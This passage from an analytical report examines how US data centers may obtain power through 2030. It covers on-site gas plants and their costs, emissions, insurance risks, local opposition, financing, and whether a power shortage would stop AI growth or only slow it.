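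Large turbines are the hardest to get. RaboResearch gives delivery times of three to seven years for large turbines and combined-cycle plants. The largest US manufacturer, GE Vernova, had a backlog of 83 GW at the end of 2025 and 116 GW by July 2026. It is now taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Data centers compete with utilities and customers in other countries for these turbines. Most of the large turbines that will power data centers in 2030 must therefore be on order already.

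To shorten the wait, some developers are buying turbines adapted from aircraft engines, which produce 25 to 50 MW each and take one to two years to arrive. Others are using refurbished industrial turbines or generators on truck trailers. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product, according to Cleanview. The South Korean manufacturer Doosan has sold 12 large turbines for US delivery, including some for Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

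Reciprocating engines have gained the most from the turbine shortage. They take 12 to 24 months to arrive and cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity, less than the $2,300 to $2,500 for a combined-cycle plant. Engine capacity planned for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, by Global Energy Monitor's count. The engines' main disadvantage is their small size. A 2 GW site that used only 2.5 MW engines would need 800 of them, not counting spares, and each would need regular maintenance.

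Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, already runs on gas engines. Satellite images from August 2026 show four finished blocks of engines. Thomas describes the plant as one of the largest on-site projects operating in the country, although it opened with almost no press coverage.

### Fuel cells, solar and small reactors

A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Fuel cells are quiet and produce little local air pollution, which makes permits easier to get. Oracle has cited a delivery time of about 90 days, but Enverus groups fuel cells with technologies that typically take 18 to 24 months to start operating. The 90 days may not include site preparation. Fuel cells cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, about twice as much as engines, and manufacturers can't yet make many.

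Solar farms take 18 to 36 months and cost $1,150 to $1,600 per kilowatt, but a kilowatt of panels produces much less energy over a year than a kilowatt of engines. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output, a data center that draws 1 GW around the clock needs at least 4 GW of them. The panels alone would cost $4.6 billion to $6.4 billion, compared with roughly $2 billion for the engines, and the site would also need batteries for nights and runs of cloudy days. The data center would have no fuel costs.

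Solar and batteries can reduce the gas a data center burns long before they can replace its gas plant, because data centers tolerate little downtime. BloombergNEF writes that renewables have played an "extremely limited role" in on-site power because they need more land and can't produce on demand. Alphabet is an exception. It bought the energy developer Intersect Power for $4.75 billion, and the deal included a combined data center and power campus under construction in Haskell County, Texas.

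Small nuclear reactors, which featured in TechRadar's headline, will contribute almost nothing by 2030. RaboResearch expects less than 2 GW of them in the United States before 2033. TerraPower has a key permit for its reactor in Wyoming but doesn't expect it to operate commercially before the early 2030s. Technology companies have also signed contracts to buy power from existing nuclear plants, but when a plant already serves the grid, such a contract doesn't by itself add supply.

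The delivery times and costs below are mostly from RaboResearch. The last column uses Enverus's forecast for all new industrial sites, of which data centers account for 88%.

| Technology | Delivery time | Cost per kilowatt | Expected on site, 2026–2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas engines | 12–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | 7.1 GW |
| Small and medium gas turbines | 12–24 months | – | 6.2 GW |
| Fuel cells | 3–24 months | $3,000–4,000 | 4.8 GW |
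| Other gas plants, including large turbines | 3–7 years for large turbines | $2,300–2,500 for combined-cycle | 11.5 GW |
| Solar and other sources without gas | 18–36 months for solar | $1,150–1,600 for solar panels | 2.0 GW |
| Small nuclear reactors | Early 2030s | – | Almost none |

### Why developers accept the cost

RaboResearch estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. For a data center drawing 1 GW all year, on-site power would cost about $44 million to $660 million more. The difference depends on the gas price, the number of spare generators, and how many years the plant runs before a grid connection replaces it.

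Even the high end is small compared with the cost of a delay. According to Cleanview, an AI data center can earn as much as $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, presumably per year. RaboResearch estimates that leaving a large cluster of AI chips idle costs $3 billion to $5 billion a year in lost revenue and depreciation. Developers can afford to pay far more than the grid price if it lets them open a year earlier, so cost is unlikely to be what keeps on-site power below 110 GW. That could change if AI revenue fell short of expectations, because opening early would earn less while the plant would cost the same.

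### Gas supply and spare generators

Data centers that build their own gas plants can avoid waiting for power lines, but they need a supply of gas. By RaboResearch's figures for engines, a 1 GW plant running around the clock would burn about 0.2 billion cubic feet a day. Supplying 110 GW from such plants would take about 22 billion cubic feet a day, roughly a fifth of current US gas production. Enverus's 22.5 GW would take only about 4% of production. National supply could probably grow to cover the smaller amount, though some sites would still need new pipelines.

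A large increase in demand would also raise the price of gas. Each $1 increase in the price per million British thermal units adds $8 to $9 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from an engine. Power plants on the grid burn the same gas, so households would pay some of the increase through their electricity bills even if data centers never used the grid.

On-site power may not avoid the winter shortages that worry grid planners, because a gas pipeline that freezes or runs short can cut off both grid plants and data center plants in the same region. A site could store diesel as a backup, but it would then face the same fuel delivery problems and pollution limits that already restrict emergency generators.

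Large generators need more backup than small ones. A 1 GW data center with four 250 MW turbines loses a quarter of its supply when one fails, while a site with 400 small engines loses very little. Enverus says engines and fuel cells can be reliable with as little as 10% extra capacity, compared with about 50% for large turbines. But RaboResearch assumes 40% to 65% extra in a cost estimate based on engine prices, so 10% may be optimistic.

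AI computing also makes it harder for on-site generators to supply steady power. During training, thousands of chips work in step and then pause together, so a site's demand can jump and drop within seconds. On the grid, many power plants absorb these swings together, but an isolated site has only its own generators and batteries. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that the swings are already causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out early.

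### Air permits and emissions

An on-site plant can avoid the utility's approval process, but it usually still needs an air pollution permit. xAI has used dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis campus since 2024, some of them without permits, and remains in legal disputes over them. It installed the mobile turbines quickly, but the disputes might make other developers hesitate to do the same.

More than a third of the projects in BloombergNEF's August data are in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott has announced a pause in data center approvals (Day and Chediak, 2026, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*). A long pause would delay many of the projects that looked easiest to build, because Texas has plenty of gas and has historically regulated lightly.

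Day and Chediak estimated emissions from 99 proposed plants with a combined capacity of 126 GW. If the plants ran at 60% of capacity, they would emit about 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That would raise the US power industry's emissions, which were about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, by roughly a fifth, or by about a third if the plants ran constantly. Two plants in West Texas, one for Amazon and one for Microsoft, could together emit as much as 45 million tonnes.

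BloombergNEF's November report gives a similar total of 345 million tonnes for all announced US plants, but puts the increase at only 10% of the power sector's 2025 emissions. Since 345 million tonnes is about 23% of those emissions, the 10% figure may exclude what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centers.

Most of the plants in these estimates will probably not open by 2030. At the emission rate Day and Chediak used, the 28 GW of generators in Enverus's forecast would emit about 70 million tonnes a year, or 5% of the power sector's total. Those emissions could continue for decades. BloombergNEF warns that once owners have paid for a gas plant, even one meant to be temporary, running it may be cheaper than switching to the grid.

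### New risks for insurers

When a data center buys power from a utility, the utility bears the risk that its generators break down. Insurers know this arrangement well and have standard products for it, the broker Brown & Brown says in Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks*. A data center owner with an on-site plant takes on a power company's risks too. If each gigawatt brings in $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue a year, losing a 1 GW plant for a day could cost around $30 million.

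Lisay reported that Howden's November findings included this shift to on-site power and the new energy risks it brings. Howden's *Is the surging data center demand reshaping how businesses look*, a page about its environmental cover, lists fuel storage and generators among the possible sources of pollution claims. A plant can also stop without damage on the site, for example because a pipeline operator cuts off the gas. Policies that pay for lost revenue only after physical damage may not cover such a shutdown.

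Sites that combine grid power, generators and batteries also risk what the broker Gallagher calls "cascading failure" in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). For instance, a brief grid fault might make a site switch to its batteries, and a battery fault could then shut down the computers before the generators have started. All three brokers earn money by arranging insurance for such risks, but the risks follow from having more equipment and more connections between it.

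### Rules that make data centers bring their own power

The Trump administration has encouraged technology companies to supply their own power. In March 2026, President Trump also announced a voluntary pledge with leading technology companies to protect consumers from higher electricity bills, and governors and utilities joined it in July. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI have signed, according to Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*.

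Many "bring your own power" rules let a data center pay for a new plant elsewhere on the grid, instead of building one on site, and draw its electricity from the grid as usual. Such a plant doesn't count toward Howden's 110 GW, because it adds to grid capacity. Yet Howden's 5% limit would reserve nearly all of that capacity for other customers. Holding data centers to a fixed share of the grid makes less sense as these rules become more common.

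In August 2026, Delaware became the first state to bar data centers from using grid power unless they bring their own clean power, according to Direct Message News' *Delaware just became the first state to bar data centers* (2026). The state also removed data centers from a tax incentive program. The aim was to stop them from passing their costs on to other customers, according to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026).

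Delaware's rule requires clean power, which makes it much harder to meet than a general requirement for data centers to supply their own power, since most of the quick options burn gas. A developer in a hurry could still try to build a gas plant and stay off the grid, if the state allowed it. The rule would then protect other customers from the cost of new power lines, but emissions would be higher.

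## Whether a power shortage would stop AI growth or slow it

The largest cloud companies have been short of computing capacity since at least 2025, and Microsoft has named power as one of the reasons. Their sales have grown faster since then, so the shortage has not stopped the boom so far. A larger shortage by 2030 could still slow it a lot, depending on whether companies can get power quickly by spending more and how much more computing they can get from the power they already have.

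### Growth during a shortage

In October 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that the company had been short of "the space or the power" to run its chips, rather than of chips themselves, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Executives expected the shortage of cloud capacity to last until at least June 2026, according to Foley's *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (2025).

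Capacity has stayed tight for longer than that. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said in October 2026, as Herrera reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). Yet sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48% in the latest quarter, after rising 41% in the year to June. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had added another gigawatt of capacity in three months and was on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years, which works out to about 41% a year.

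Amazon's cloud business has also grown quickly while reporting a shortage of capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 (Millward, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, 2026). In the following quarter, the cloud business's sales rose 39.3%, the fastest growth in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Jassy expects growth of 40% in each of the next two years.

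Sales are an imperfect measure of growth in US data centers because both companies sell cloud services worldwide and can raise prices or fit more work onto the same machines. But physical measures also rose. US data centers used 25% more grid power in 2025 than in 2024, by S&P Global's count. *AI energy use*, a page of Epoch AI's collected research, puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

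Much of the planned construction is still at an early stage. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 GW running, in Abilene, Texas. Six more US sites were under construction, and Epoch AI projects that Stargate will exceed 9 GW by 2029. Most of that capacity has yet to come online, so a severe power shortage could still affect it.

### What late projects do to the growth rate

Kathryn Burke of Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to run late. Delays like these would slow growth without stopping it, because late data centers still open, and others that were due earlier open in the meantime.

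In BloombergNEF's main forecast, US capacity grows from 47 GW in 2025 to 118 GW in 2030, or about 20% a year. Suppose 55% of each year's new capacity opens one year late. By the end of 2030, the delayed capacity from earlier years would be open, and only the delayed part of that year's additions, about 11 GW, would be missing. The total would be 107 GW, with average growth of 18% a year since 2025. With two-year delays, the total would be about 98 GW and average growth 16%. The real effect would be smaller, because BloombergNEF's forecast already allows for some energy constraints.

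Delays do more harm when they keep getting longer. If projects due in 2027 are one year late and those due in 2030 are four years late, few projects will open between 2028 and 2034. Burke's estimate includes how many projects will be late, but not how late they will be or whether the delays are growing, so it can't show whether a power shortage would stop AI growth or only slow it.

A count of the projects that developers have delayed or cancelled for lack of power is also hard to find. A developer that can't get a grid connection may move the project or build its own power plant. xAI's Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). A count of grid delays would list Memphis as a failure, even though the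 data center was running.

Companies don't always give the cause of a delay. Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, less than the $50 billion-plus it had forecast, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Hood partly attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Those companies may have been waiting for power, but they could also have been short of equipment or electricians.

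### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Some early reports give a lower number because votes were still being counted. For example, Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) reports 33 restrictions that had passed or were leading late on election night.

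Ohio was the center of the movement against data centers, according to *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026). Voters' main concerns were electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so 40 restrictions leave plenty of places to build. These votes also took place where opponents were organized enough to get a measure on the ballot, and the average town is probably less hostile. But developers can't use the average town because they need land, fiber-optic cables and a strong power line nearby, and the places that have all three are the ones where residents have already seen data centers arrive. Opposition also extends beyond those places, since 61% of adults in a University of Pennsylvania survey that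 Arshad cites opposed new data centers in their area.

Community action led developers to postpone 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to McKinsey, which has one of the few figures on the effect of opposition. At that pace, 16 GW would be postponed in a year, slightly more than the 14 GW that BloombergNEF expects to open each year. Many of the postponed projects might never have opened anyway, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the effect of opposition. Developers announced another 101 GW between December and July.

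Opposition to data centers causes delays separately from a lack of power, but the two are connected through electricity bills. The Cornell researchers estimate data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase adds 6% to 10% to the bill if the utility passes it all on. Scarce power raises prices further, which gives residents more reason to vote against the next project.

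The evidence on bills is mixed, though. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) cites a Berkeley Lab study in which states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower retail prices. More customers were sharing the cost of the existing grid. The effect can reverse once the grid needs expensive additions. According to an independent market monitor, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and data centers contributed up to a quarter of that rise.

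### Finance, chips and insurance

AI companies could run short of money before they run short of power. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Over the past 12 months, its free cash flow, the cash left after expenses and investment, was minus $42.4 billion. Meta's has also turned negative. Companies can cover these shortfalls for a while by borrowing or using savings, but only as long as lenders and shareholders expect the investment to pay off.

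Part of the expected income comes from a few AI developers. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services by May 2033, however much it uses. Such contracts make it easier to pay for data centers, provided the developers earn enough to honor them.

Chips and memory are also a problem, mainly because of their price. Expensive components, including memory, add $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026, or about 9% of the total. In a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov, chips limit US AI output at 2024 levels of infrastructure, and power becomes the limit by 2028. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) gives some of the numbers. US AI systems produce about 125 tokens (words or pieces of words) per person per day, and the available energy could support about 44,500, rising to 225,000 by 2028. Output would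 have to grow about 1,800-fold for power to be the limit by then, so the date looks very uncertain.

*Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that skeptical insurers are the newest obstacle for developers, who already face equipment shortages, angry neighbors and slow permits. Lenders rarely finance a large building without insurance, so a project that already has power can still be delayed. Insurance is the only one of these obstacles that Howden, an insurance broker, is in business to solve.

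More power on the grid wouldn't solve any of these problems. Some of them also reduce the power shortage, because data centers that can't be financed or permitted don't need electricity.

### The case that power will be the limit

Many people in the industry think electricity is the tightest limit on AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and warned that the country's energy system wasn't ready for such fast growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every future data center will be "power-limited". Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger AI clusters if it could get the energy. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With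 the Grid*, OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when asked what would most speed up the supply of computing.

These executives know their own bottlenecks better than outsiders. They also want governments to speed up permits and power line construction, and Huang sells chips partly on how much computing they do per watt. Their statements are good evidence that power is scarce today, but they don't show that growth will stop, and Meta has kept building throughout.

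Wood Mackenzie makes the most detailed case. It says most new power lines will come too late for 2030, and it doubts that on-site power can be scaled up in the meantime. The batteries that protect generators from swings in AI computing's power demand must respond faster than most products on the market can, and each site needs its own solution.

The gas industry would also have to build much faster, adding 13 to 16 GW of new plants a year through 2035 in Wood Mackenzie's scenarios, compared with 4 GW a year from 2023 to 2025. But data center demand grows in both scenarios, by 21% a year in the fast one and 13% in the moderate one, a rate that would still nearly double demand in under six years.

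McKinsey also expects a shortage, but its figures imply that data centers' power use would keep growing, more slowly, even if nobody filled it. The US has about 40 GW of spare capacity that can run on demand, and developers have committed to build another 100 GW by 2030. Retirements will remove 50 to 75 GW. That leaves 65 to 90 GW for about 120 GW of new demand, a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW. If data centers got only the 65 to 90 GW, their total power would rise from about 53 GW in 2025 to between 118 and 143 GW in 2030, growing 17% to 22% a year instead of 27%.

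This is probably too optimistic, because some of the spare capacity is in the wrong states and other customers will want a share of it. But even with the large national shortage in this forecast, data centers could still more than double their power use.

### The case that AI companies can pay for power

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued in "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" that power is, in the words of the essay's subtitle, "less of a bottleneck than you think". The essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter in which writers give their own views, not necessarily those of the organization.

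In a July 2026 overview, Ostrovsky similarly concludes that US energy production will "probably" keep up with data centers, mainly because electricity costs little compared with AI hardware. Companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even from expensive sources. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

The Stargate campus in Abilene will cost well over $40 billion and draw up to 1.2 GW, which is at least $33 billion per gigawatt. If the owners write that off over five years, the annual cost is about $6.7 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of grid power for a year costs about $0.8 billion at RaboResearch's price of $90 to $95 per megawatt-hour, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only about 11%.

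The same numbers give a rough break-even price for electricity. At Cleanview's high estimate, an AI data center earns $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year, which leaves $3.3 billion to $5.3 billion after $6.7 billion for the building and hardware. The owner could therefore pay about $380 to $610 per megawatt-hour and break even, ignoring staff, interest and other costs. That is four to six times the grid price, and more than most factories could pay and stay open.

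The result depends heavily on revenue. If the data center earned only $8 billion a year, the break-even price would fall to about $150, which is within RaboResearch's range for on-site gas power. AI companies can outbid almost anyone for electricity while AI is very profitable, but they couldn't if customers started paying much less for AI.

### Where money can't buy a faster connection

A company can get turbines by paying more, but in most places it isn't allowed to buy an earlier place in the queue for a grid connection. US grid operators generally handle requests in the order they arrive, for a small fee, according to Works in Progress. The median wait for a power plant to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. A data center worth billions of dollars a year can wait months behind a project that its developer later abandons.

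Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity but can't get it to data centers quickly. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. The article proposes auctions in which the highest bidders would get faster studies, which would let AI companies use their money in the way Ostrovsky expects. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* likewise blames energy policies from years of low growth.

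Epoch AI and Wood Mackenzie disagree less than they appear to. Both think data centers will eventually get power, and both expect companies to pay extra for on-site plants in the meantime. They differ on how many of those plants will work at a large scale before the grid can meet demand. The evidence so far is mostly from single sites, such as xAI's, and 122 days for 140 MW doesn't show that the industry can add 20 GW a year this way.

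High profits help companies pay for electricity, but also give them less reason to go without it for a few hours, even if agreeing to be a flexible load would get them connected sooner.

Politics could also limit what money can buy, since regulators who worry about household bills might refuse a connection at any price.

### Building elsewhere

Companies that can't get power in Virginia or Texas can build in another state or country. AI developers once needed to keep the chips for a large training run close together, but they could now link several sites by fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW training run could work across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. It expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, which suggests spreading out has drawbacks. Sites that only answer users' questions don't need to work together.

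The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so other countries have room to catch up. Microsoft opened 88 data centers in the year to June 2026, including 31 on five continents in the last quarter. The Emirati company G42 is due to build a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that several US companies will help to run. Epoch AI lists it as planned for 2030.

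Based on the estimates of spare US supply, data centers may need 50 GW from outside the grid by 2030. That one campus would replace about a tenth of this. Data centers in the Gulf also face risks that those in Ohio don't, as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers showed in March 2026. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail AI construction but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment.

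Building data centers abroad would keep AI growing but wouldn't sustain the US boom. The shift would affect American construction firms and utilities, but might hardly affect American AI companies.

### More computing from the same power

Even if data centers got no more electricity, they could keep increasing their computing by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. After five years at that rate, new chips would do about 5.4 times as much computing per watt. McKinsey expects data center companies to make more of these replacements after 2030.

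Software improvements also help AI grow with limited power. Microsoft says it quadrupled the work its systems handle for its Copilot assistant on the same infrastructure between January and July 2026. The IEA finds that electricity use per AI task is falling at a rate "unprecedented in energy history".

Efficiency gains haven't reduced total electricity demand so far, because people use more AI and developers train larger models. The power needed to train the most advanced models has doubled every year despite better chips. But even if companies can't get all the electricity they want, efficiency gains still let them produce more with what they have.

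One large source of energy savings is mostly gone. Businesses saved energy in the 2010s by moving from their own server rooms to more efficient data centers, but AI companies already use efficient data centers, as Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026*.

Operators can also convert existing sites to AI. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's 30 GW of AI data centers, its share is about 22 GW, less than half of the 47 GW BloombergNEF counts for all US data centers. The other 25 GW runs websites, company software and cryptocurrency mining. Converting a fifth of it would give AI another 5 GW without a new grid connection. Cryptocurrency mines are probably the easiest to convert, because their owners can switch them off without cutting off customers. But older buildings often can't cool racks of AI chips without expensive work, and most ordinary computing would still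 have to run elsewhere.

### An example of growth under a limit

The table uses Howden's scenario to estimate how fast data centers could grow with a limited power supply, given different shares of grid capacity. The calculation starts from the reconstructed 80 GW of demand in 2025, which would reach 190 GW in 2030 at Howden's growth rate. Grid capacity grows by 2% a year, from 1,600 to about 1,767 GW, and on-site plants supply another 22.5 GW by 2030, as Enverus forecasts.

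| Data centers' share of grid capacity in 2030 | Supply from the grid | Total with on-site power | Average growth per year | Compared with 190 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3% | 58 GW | about 80 GW | 0% | 110 GW short |
| 5% (Howden's limit) | 88 GW | about 110 GW | 7% | 80 GW short |
| 7.5% | 132 GW | 155 GW | 14% | 35 GW short |
| 9.5% | 168 GW | 190 GW | 19% | Equal |
| 10% | 177 GW | 199 GW | 20% | 9 GW above |

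With Howden's 5% limit, data center power still grows by about 7% a year, though that is much slower than 19%. For growth to stop, the grid would have to supply about 22 GW less to data centers in 2030 than it did in 2025, which would mean taking power from sites already running. A 10% share would meet all the projected demand.

The example ignores location and peak hours, so real growth could be lower than the table suggests for any given share.

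AI could grow faster than data centers as a whole. If AI starts with 22 GW and gets all 30 GW of growth that the 5% limit allows, its power supply grows 19% a year and reaches about 52 GW after five years. If the average chip in use also becomes 40% more efficient each year, AI computing grows about 13-fold over the same period.

Without the limit, AI would get all 110 GW of growth, and its computing would grow about 32-fold. The limit would leave AI with roughly 40% of that computing in 2030. AI would reach the 13-fold level about a year and a half late. This is a rough estimate, partly because the 22 GW and the 80 GW come from sources that measure capacity differently. Less progress on chips would lengthen the delay.

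### How a slowdown could turn into a halt

A long delay in getting power could hurt AI growth more by discouraging investment than by limiting electricity. Companies order chips before they know exactly when their data centers will have power. If the power comes late, the chips lose value in storage as better ones reach the market. A few such cases could persuade companies to cut their orders, and investors who had bought in expecting 40% annual growth might not want to keep investing if growth fell to 15%.

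A shortage also gives companies that already have power more money and a reason to build, because they can charge more for computing when it is scarce. That may be part of why Microsoft and Amazon have grown so quickly while short of capacity. Companies that have borrowed heavily for data centers that aren't connected yet are in the most danger. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its 2027 financial year, so it could probably wait out a delay more easily than most.
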